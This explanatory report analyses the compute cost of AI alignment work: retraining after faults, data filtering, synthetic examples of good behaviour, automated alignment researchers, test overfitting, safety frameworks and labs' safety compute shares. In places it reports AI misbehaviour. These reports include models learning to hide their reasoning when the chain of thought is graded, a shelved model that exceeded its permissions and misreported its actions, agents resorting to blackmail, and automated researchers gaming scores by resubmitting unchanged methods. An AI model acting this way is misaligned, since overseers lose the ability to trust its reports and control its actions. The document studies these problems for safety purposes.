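Even for open-weight models, the experiment shows resistance only to attacks that use fairly little compute. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, and used 305 million tokens, 0.06% of the amount of text used in training. Filtering also did nothing to stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt. The questions tested harmless facts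 as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the results can't show how much a model would help someone trying to build a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false biology into the last stage of training. It brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often made the filtered models score better on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the false text still made them more familiar with biology.

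### Adding examples of good behaviour

Tice and colleagues tested whether stories and articles about AI in the training data affect how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained four models with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing the safe action for one model and the unsafe action for the other. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option.

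| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped much more than filtering did. Many of them show an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas filtered text rarely describes such choices.

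The effect survived a modest amount of later training. All four models had the same supervised tuning on about 4 billion tokens, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read the good examples. Surprisingly, the model that had read the bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away.

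None of the models went through long reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the effect would persist after such training. A two-way choice is also weak evidence of how a model would act over hundreds of steps with real tools.

It is also unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning could have done as well. The 150,000 safety examples in the tuning data mostly dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. Fine-tuning on examples closer to the test would have been a fairer comparison.

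The best evidence on that question comes from Tice and colleagues, who tested adding the good examples later. The finished model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when they included the examples throughout training, and 15.2% when they added them in a short extra run after mid-training. The paper describes this extra run as the final 1% of training, but at a billion tokens it was only about 0.2% of the total. If every token took the same compute, the extra run would have taken about 36 H100-hours, or $73 at $2 an hour, compared with $40,000 for all of the training. Adding the examples only in mid-training would have taken about 1,800 H100-hours.

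Such a short run on a finished base model is very close to fine-tuning, and it used fewer tokens than the supervised tuning that came next. The experiment shows that these documents can improve behaviour, but it gives developers little reason to repeat all of pre-training to include them. Developers who added the run to a finished product would have to repeat all of post-training, unless the documents work equally well when added after post-training, which Tice and colleagues did not test.

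Writing the documents also takes compute. A model with 32 billion parameters, the largest open model the researchers used, would have needed about 1.5% as many FLOP as the training run to write all 5.5 billion tokens of good examples. The short run needed less than a tenth of those tokens. No one knows whether a much larger model would need more. If the extra run were still 0.2% of training, it would take about 27 billion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion.

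Including the good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%. Tice and colleagues did not have the budget to repeat the pre-training runs and see how much scores vary by chance, so some of that difference may be noise.

On this evidence, developers can add good behaviour late in training, but they have to exclude unwanted knowledge from the start if they want it to stay out.

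### When training graded the reasoning by mistake

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If an error in training makes the reward depend on the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score, and could then look safer than it is. The surest repair is to fix the error and repeat the affected reinforcement learning, because it is hard to tell afterwards what the model has learned to hide.

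Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use, office work and some science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much the error changed the finished model, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it.

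Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two previous incidents. One was an error that affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, and the other was an earlier exposure in Opus 4 that seems to have come from unclear priorities. It also notes that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not rely much on readable reasoning. That would have made a rerun less urgent, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, again lists exposure of reasoning to grading, along with a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

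OpenAI found a similar error when it scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect graded reasoning. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account, the company reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant without the error, and a score for how well the model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour did not change. OpenAI did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

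For that model, OpenAI relied on evidence that took less compute to gather. Access to the reasoning had not made an easily measured difference to the grader's scores, and the score for revealing misbehaviour had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to the grader than the accidents had, and the properties OpenAI checked did not change much. It concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

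Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt in a thousand, and the grader penalized it only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average scores stayed almost the same. Redwood Research put the chance that the error had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%. A rerun might not show whether this had happened, since comparing average scores could miss the same rare change.

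Repeating one model's training may also leave part of the fault in place. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, and a later model can learn from that text to hide its reasoning. Developers would then have to replace the text as well.

Preventing the error would have cost far less than repeating the training. Redwood Research guesses that someone at Anthropic could have found the larger error in a few hours, and that a process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Repeating only the reinforcement learning in a $500 million final run would cost about $45 million if it used a tenth as much compute as pre-training, and $250 million if it used as much. Redwood suggests checking 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. This would almost certainly reveal the error if 8% of examples contained reasoning, but would have at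 most a 1% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of samples. For rarer errors, developers could alter the reasoning automatically and see whether the reward changes.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It announced the decision on September 28. In internal tests, the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking first, and it did not always report its actions accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

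Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that the new model was better in some ways, including that it was less inclined to avoid work. Training a model to finish more tasks might also teach it to ignore limits that get in the way, so the two changes could be related, but OpenAI has not said that they are.

OpenAI has reportedly kept the base model for further reinforcement learning, so it doesn't have to pay for pre-training again. That choice makes sense because the faults are in how the model carries out tasks, not in what it knows. The company gave no new release date. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a strong model to sell, which would have made the decision less costly.

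### The cost of repeating everything

The effect of a repeat on a developer's budget depends on three numbers:

added share of R&D compute = final runs' share of R&D compute × fraction of the run repeated × number of repeats

If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, repeating all of them once in full adds 10%. For OpenAI in 2024, that would have added about $500 million to $5 billion. At MiniMax, where final runs took a larger share, it would have added about 23%. The increase is small because the developer doesn't have to repeat the experiments that led to the final run. Based on the two cases in the table above, repeating only the reinforcement learning would add between 0.9% and 5%.

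A company whose compute budget grows by much more than 10% each year can cover a 10% increase. The delay is harder to accept. A full repeat takes at least four months, and the developer still has to evaluate the result, which may have a new fault. Doubling the number of chips would at best halve the time, and the extra chips would have to come from other work. If the next model was due to be trained on the same chips, it would be late too.

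AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A leading developer that spent four months repeating a whole training run before release could therefore lose most of its lead over models that anyone can download.

A developer can avoid most of the cost and delay by making the change in the next model it already plans to pre-train. Filtering the text or adding 1% of new documents would add little to that run. Until the new model is ready, the company would still have to use filters and fine-tuning on the faulty one or keep it off the market.

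## How many rounds alignment work needs, and on what size of model

A round of alignment work is one change to a model followed by one test. For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on a billion tokens and running the 200-task agentic evaluation from the earlier example takes about 0.05% of the pre-training compute, so a hundred rounds take about 5%. If researchers do the tuning and testing on a model a twentieth the size, a hundred rounds take about 0.25% of the larger model's pre-training compute. If every round on the full-size model also repeats a reinforcement learning stage that uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training, a hundred rounds take about ten times as much compute as pre-training.

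The highest of these totals is about 4,000 times the lowest. People who disagree about whether compute limits alignment work are often disagreeing about which kind of round the work needs.

### The two views

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety researchers have to work on frontier systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same year that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. The reasoning is that weak models can't have certain faults. For example, a model that loses track of its work after 20 steps can't pursue a hidden goal over 500, and one that never suspects it is being tested can't behave well only during tests. Developers don't know in advance which fix will work, so they have to try and test fixes repeatedly on a model that has the fault. Mythos Preview is one such model, and Anthropic didn't learn that it exceeded its permissions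 until staff began using it.

On this view, developers also can't carry much alignment work over from one generation of models to the next. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has said that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* In the same article, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, says that good behaviour in a limited assistant role is very little evidence about how more capable and independent systems will behave. Each new model would then need its own long series of expensive rounds.

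The opposing view is that alignment researchers can work as capability researchers do, trying ideas on small models and saving full-sized runs for the best recipe. Small models also flatter users, make up facts and comply with disguised harmful requests, so researchers can study many faults in them. They can afford to test hundreds of variants on small models, repeat each with different random seeds and remove one ingredient at a time to see what it contributed. A developer who can afford only a few attempts on the large model may learn that a fix worked without learning why.

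Hardly anyone disputes that small models are useful or that developers need to test the final model. The main disagreement is over how many ideas that work on a small model still work at full scale. If most do, a few rounds on the full-size model are enough, but if few do, rounds on small models save very little compute.

### What published research has depended on

A 2026 analysis examined 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much the central result of each depended on access to a capable model. A score of 1 means the result needed no AI model, and 2 means models behind the frontier were enough. A score of 3 means stronger models improved the work, but the result also held with models behind the frontier. A score of 4 means researchers could not have established the result without a frontier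 model. GPT-5.6 Sol found enough evidence to score 477 of the 521.

| Score | All scored work | Most cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The share of work that depended on frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. It was highest, at 8.9%, in work on controlling and monitoring untrusted models, where a weak model can do little to get around the safeguards. All of the theoretical work scored 2 or lower, as did 86.5% of the work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

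Only 13 papers scored 4, the top category, and the 1.9% for 2025 is about five papers. The analysis's author checked ten scores by hand, agreed with five, and differed by one point on the rest. None of the ten papers had scored 4, so the check didn't test the most important category. On a sample of 100 papers, a prompt worded to favour finding dependence raised the share scoring 4 from zero to 5%, which is still low.

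A bigger problem is that models below the frontier can still be large. A 2025 study in which AI agents resorted to blackmail scored 3, partly because DeepSeek-R1 also resorted to blackmail in 79% of the main trials. R1 was behind the frontier, but its base model took 2.66 million GPU-hours to pre-train. The frontier also moves, so a model behind it in 2025 could be stronger than any model available in 2023.

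Selection effects probably lower the share too. Researchers outside the large companies can't retrain a frontier model, so they choose questions they can answer without one, and the companies don't publish everything they do. Some scores may have the opposite effect. OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, scored 4 because the study showed the result only on o1, but a weaker model might have worked too.

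The analysis is good evidence that researchers can discover most kinds of faults and fixes without the best available model. It can't show how many rounds a company needs to correct a particular model before release, because papers seldom report that.

### Automated researchers and 150 tries at each fault

The best public count of rounds comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, they chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents worked in parallel on that fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30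 minutes on one H200 chip and received a score.

The score came from three to five public benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark it measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark. The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

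Each fault took roughly 150 scored rounds. Training across all the rounds used about 75 GPU-hours, or $150 at $2 an hour, and the agents cost at most $960 at about $4 an hour each. Excluding scoring, the whole search therefore cost up to about $1,110. That is close to the maximum cost of one human proposal, $1,200, since Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea.

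Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. The researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of rounds of testing and revision that take little compute than for agents having better ideas.

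On average, the searches reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, or around 40 rounds. Chen and colleagues also ran methods from different points in the rankings through Petri, the automated audit described earlier, in which a judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For deception, the worst-ranked method scored 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. The top-ranked methods therefore did little or no better on the audit than the mid-ranked ones, though four methods for each of two faults are too few to establish a pattern.

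The agents also worked on larger models, tackling ten faults at once and using Petri to score each attempt.

| Model | Rounds | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten searches on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters | about 150 each | one H200 for 30 minutes per round | up to 48 hours each |
| GLM-4-32B | 341 | 96 H100s | 7 days |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 227 | 96 H100s | 7 days |
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 | more than 50 | not given | about 60 hours |

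Each week-long run had about 16,000 H100-hours available, worth $32,000 at $2 an hour. That comes to 47 H100-hours per round for the 32-billion-parameter model and 71 for the larger one, roughly a hundred times the training time per round in the small searches. The whole run is still only about 1.6% of the GPU-hours used to pre-train Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues stopped the Qwen run 80 hours after the winning attempt, and none of the 112 later attempts improved on it.

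The Opus 4.8 experiment is the closest to real product development. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the training data for a checkpoint that had gone through initial supervised training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best recipe used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The search optimised scores on a Petri audit, so the best recipe's result is probably a little inflated. The released model also had to meet many requirements that the audit doesn't cover.

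Anthropic calls the recipe roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure used more than 30 million. Anthropic doesn't say how many times it corrected and retested the released model, so outsiders can't tell whether 50 rounds are many or few by its normal standards.

Other work also points to rounds that need few people. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that carries out safety fine-tuning with minimal human help and reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. But all these agents had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare faults have no benchmark, and that faults which appear only over days of work would make each round much slower. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that much alignment research consists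 of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to check. Even if no agent is attempting sabotage, agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and running more rounds wouldn't help if nobody could tell which had succeeded.

### Whether small-model results carry over

Chen and colleagues tested each selected method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the one the agents had used to find it. The improvement held up for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, and for nearly all under Petri. This is encouraging, but the increase in size is modest, since a model 4.7 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter one has only 33 billion parameters. The experiments on GLM, Qwen and Opus don't extend the range, because the agents searched for new fixes on those larger models instead of transferring fixes from small ones.

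Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up only as good as its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could have with perfect teaching. With a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

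Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The method may have depended on quirks of the small models or of the chat data the agents used. On the small models, the method did work in new subjects, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. Anthropic tried only one idea on Sonnet 4 and scored it in a simple way, so the result may be weak evidence about other ideas, but it shows that a gain on small models may not hold on a larger one.

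Some faults also vary with model size. In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in the largest ones. A team testing only the smaller models could easily have concluded that the fault didn't exist. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of many models, suggests that models need some minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. It also finds that post-training matters more than size, because models built on the same base often differed more in safety than models from unrelated companies. Both results are compatible with a size threshold above which a well-chosen mid-sized model is a reasonable substitute for a large one.

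None of these experiments tested whether a fix survives the long reinforcement learning that may follow it, which is the hardest step. Chen and colleagues say they didn't check whether their improvements last through extensive training on other tasks. The improvements may not last, because the reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested had become much less safe after such training.

The evidence seems to favour using both small and full-sized models. Suppose a developer tries 150 ideas on a model a twentieth the size and then runs 50 rounds on the full model, as in the Opus experiment. At 0.05% per full-sized round, the small rounds take about 0.4% of the large model's pre-training compute and the full-sized ones about 2.5%. If each of the 50 full-sized rounds also needed a reinforcement learning stage that uses a tenth of pre-training compute, those stages alone would take five times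 as much compute as pre-training. In practice the developer could run only a few such rounds. Testing on small models can greatly reduce the number of ideas that need a full-scale trial, but it can't show whether the chosen idea will still work after the rest of the large model's training.

### Picking the best fix by the same test

Even if every round were free, a developer couldn't keep running rounds against one test and trust the results. Suppose twenty fixes are equally good, each leaving a true failure rate of 2%, and the developer measures each on 500 trials. The standard error of each measurement is:

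√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

Each fix will fail ten times on average, but by chance some will fail more often and some less. The luckiest of the twenty will typically fail four or five times, an apparent failure rate of about 0.9%. The developer would pick that one and report less than half its true failure rate, even with no mistake in the testing. With 150 equally good fixes, about as many as the agents tried for each fault, the luckiest would appear to fail only 0.6% of the time.

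Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. With 2,000 trials per fix, the best of the twenty would appear to fail about 1.4% of the time. If one fix has a true failure rate of 1% and the other nineteen remain at 2%, the developer would pick the better one a little less than half the time with 500 trials per fix, and more than nine times in ten with 2,000.

For agentic tests that use 10 million tokens per attempt, running 500 trials on each of the twenty fixes takes about 0.2% of the compute for pre-training on 15 trillion tokens, and running 2,000 takes 0.9%. Retesting only the winning fix on fresh trials takes less compute and gives an unbiased result to correct the reported figure. This works only once per set of trials, because if the developer dislikes the result and reuses the trials to test another fix, they become part of the selection and the new result is no longer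 unbiased.

The automated researchers discovered that scores vary by chance and exploited this. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that chance also inflates the best score out of about 150, even without cheating. To limit the problem, they let the agents optimise one set of benchmarks, used another benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and kept Petri for the final check.

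Repeating a test makes its result more precise but doesn't show whether a fix works on other kinds of test. In one experiment, a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the winning method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, meaning that it made the model worse there. Three teams each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods showed almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they hadn't optimised for.

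Repeated attempts also make the checks for side effects less reliable. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more requests, so the week-long runs rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more than the original. On GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring attempt closed more than twice as much of the gap as the eventual winner but failed this check. Both winners barely passed, the Qwen winner by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When hundreds of models go through a noisy check, some that should fail will pass by luck, and choosing the model with the highest safety score tends to select one of them.

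The capability check in the small-model searches had a similar weakness. It used 200 to 300 questions per subject, too few to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed the check. If a developer repeated such a fix for several faults in turn, the model could lose a lot of capability without failing any check.

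A developer who runs many rounds therefore needs new tests as well as more compute. Someone has to write the tests and check that they measure the right behaviour. Chen and colleagues, for example, inspected by hand about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered.

### How often companies have to retest

AI companies' safety frameworks, which link test results to safeguards, require far fewer rounds than alignment researchers run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks, nine of which specify when or how often the company will test its models. It also covers the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. The table gives some of the rules as of December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework listed there.

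| Policy or law | When it calls for testing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods |
| OpenAI | Before releasing any frontier model, and for updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability |
| Google DeepMind | At first release, then for versions with meaningful new capabilities |
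| Microsoft | During and after pre-training, before release, and at least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months as a goal, or sooner if performance increases sixfold |
| Amazon | During training, before release, and before major updates that could increase capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release, with an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
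| California Senate Bill 53 | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |

Following these schedules takes little compute. A full assessment of ten evaluations, each the size of the earlier example, would take about 0.4% of pre-training compute. Repeating it every three months would take less than 2% a year.

Most of the triggers for repeating an assessment concern gains in capability. A company that fine-tunes a released model to be more honest, but not more capable, would often not have to repeat the assessment under its own policy, even though fixing one fault can worsen another. California's rule is broader because it covers any substantial modification, but a small fine-tuning run might not count as one.

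Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they apply the policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Stelling and colleagues found that vague and discretionary wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. For example, a rule that calls for testing after a "meaningful" new capability leaves the company to decide what counts as meaningful.

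## How much of their compute laboratories give to safety

The number of rounds a company can run depends on how much compute it sets aside for safety, and companies rarely disclose that. Anthropic has published the most precise figure, reporting that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026. OpenAI has made a pledge, described a shift of compute towards safety and given the overhead of a monitoring system, but each of its percentages refers to a different total. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a safety share.

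### Anthropic's 6%

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. Anthropic wants AI companies to measure how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their compute. It chose compute partly because outsiders can check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

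The estimate covers July 13 to 20. Its definition of safety work includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That rule is conservative only for projects that serve both aims equally. If Anthropic assigned every other project to the aim it served more, a project that was 60% about safety would count entirely as safety.

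In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Six percent of that is about $14 million a week. The company's compute spending more than doubled by the third quarter, so 6% could be as much as $30 million a week in July. Even $14 million would rent the chips for more than 400 of the week-long automated searches that Chen and colleagues ran on mid-sized models.

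Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research made up 12% of all AI R&D compute, whatever its purpose.

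The first reading is much more likely. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counts mixed projects as capability work. This lowers the safety share but doesn't change how much research AI carries out, so the reason applies to both figures only if both are safety shares. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a third version, in which 6 to 12% of computing resources go to "safety monitoring". That description is too narrow if the total also includes alignment and interpretability research.

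If 12% is a safety share, AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute. Otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. If it used a fifth, for example, safety's share of the remaining research would be 4.5%:

0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4.5% = 6%

One possible reason for the difference is that large training runs, which are mostly capability work, fall outside the AI-driven category. Another is that Anthropic's safety researchers hand more of their experiments to Claude than other staff do.

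Anthropic also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of its investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A researcher can spend a month studying one model's internals and use only a few hundred GPU-hours, while pre-training a frontier model takes many millions. Safety could therefore account for a much larger share of Anthropic's researchers than of its compute.

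So far, the 6% depends on how Anthropic itself sorts its projects. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, who would have access to its internal data and monitor measurements like this one. It also expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

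The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so the amount would stay fixed while the company grew. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's capacity grew by a factor of 3.2 to 4.5 during 2025. If OpenAI had made the same pledge at the end of 2024, the promised compute would have fallen from 20% of its capacity to between 4 and 6% a year later.

The wording also left unclear how the compute would be spread over the four years. OpenAI could have kept the pledge by giving the team a fifth of those chips for all four years, or by spreading one 20% allotment over the period at 5% a year. It didn't say how much compute it had secured, so outsiders couldn't have checked whether it did either.

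Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips.

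The two accounts support each other, although Fortune's sources were anonymous and Leike gave no numbers. They are good evidence that the team wanted more compute than it got, but they can't show how far OpenAI fell short of the pledge, because that depends on which version of the pledge the company meant.

OpenAI's next public figure came in September 2026, when Mark Chen, a senior executive, told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety. Because this figure measures a change, outsiders would also need to know how much compute safety had before the move to calculate its total share.

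Some of the shift may be temporary. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. The chips used for those tests could have gone back to training once the larger runs resumed.

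### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders have estimates of the total compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI (now SpaceXAI), but not of the part that goes to safety. Epoch AI tracks the compute these companies use for research and for serving customers. But outsiders cannot tell from the type of chip or the size of the power supply whether a job trains a stronger model or tests one for deception.

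Publications are sometimes used as a substitute for figures on compute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of AI companies' published research that is about safety, and finds a clear downward trend at Anthropic. A language model sorted the titles of 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The comparison does not include Meta or xAI.

The trend at Anthropic may partly reflect what the company chooses to publish. Its safety research could have stayed the same size while the teams behind products such as Claude Code began to publish more. Publication counts are a poor guide to compute, because a theoretical paper may need no GPUs and a company may never publish an evaluation that used thousands of GPU-hours.

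### Monitoring as a running cost

A monitor uses compute for as long as the model it watches is working, while evaluations and fine-tuning use compute only when developers run them. Constantin reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. The system covers only the riskiest work, and OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

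An overhead of 20% is not a safety share of 20%. If a job takes 100 GPU-hours and the monitor adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of 120 hours, or about 17%. The effect on the whole company depends on how much work the monitor covers:

added compute = overhead × share of compute that the monitor covers

Monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's total R&D compute if the covered work used a tenth of that compute, and 10% if OpenAI extended monitoring to work that used half.

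A monitor uses more compute the more work it has to read, so monitoring can take far more compute than fine-tuning. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 research and engineering agents running at any one time. It screened every action before it took effect, which meant more than a billion decisions that month.

Safety classifiers, which screen customers' requests and the model's answers, also use compute whenever the model runs. Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in January 2025, added 23.7% to the compute for running the model. A new version a year later added about 1%.

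Most of the saving came from no longer giving every conversation the same scrutiny. A very cheap first check, which reuses calculations the main model has already made, looks at everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier:

overhead = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

Suppose the first check adds 0.5% to the compute used for every exchange, and the second adds 20% for each exchange it reads. If the first check sends one exchange in 40 to the second, the total overhead is 1%.

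Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. An overhead of 23.7% on all of that traffic would cost about $560 million, and an overhead of 1% would cost about $24 million.

OpenAI's 20% could fall in the same way, though perhaps not as far. A company can use a check that needs little compute to clear most customer conversations, because nearly all are harmless. But it may want a capable monitor to read everything an agent does when the agent has access to the company's own systems.

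### Why the percentages are hard to compare

These figures need to be shares of the same total to be comparable, so the table converts them to shares of R&D compute. The results are rough because the conversion uses OpenAI's 2024 ratio of R&D compute to all compute and Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026.

| Published figure | What it is a percentage of | Equivalent in R&D compute | Main assumption |
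|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety work, 6% | R&D compute in one week | 6% | none |
| OpenAI's shift to safety, 5 to 10% | Unclear | 7 to 14%, on top of any earlier safety work | Chen meant all of OpenAI's compute |
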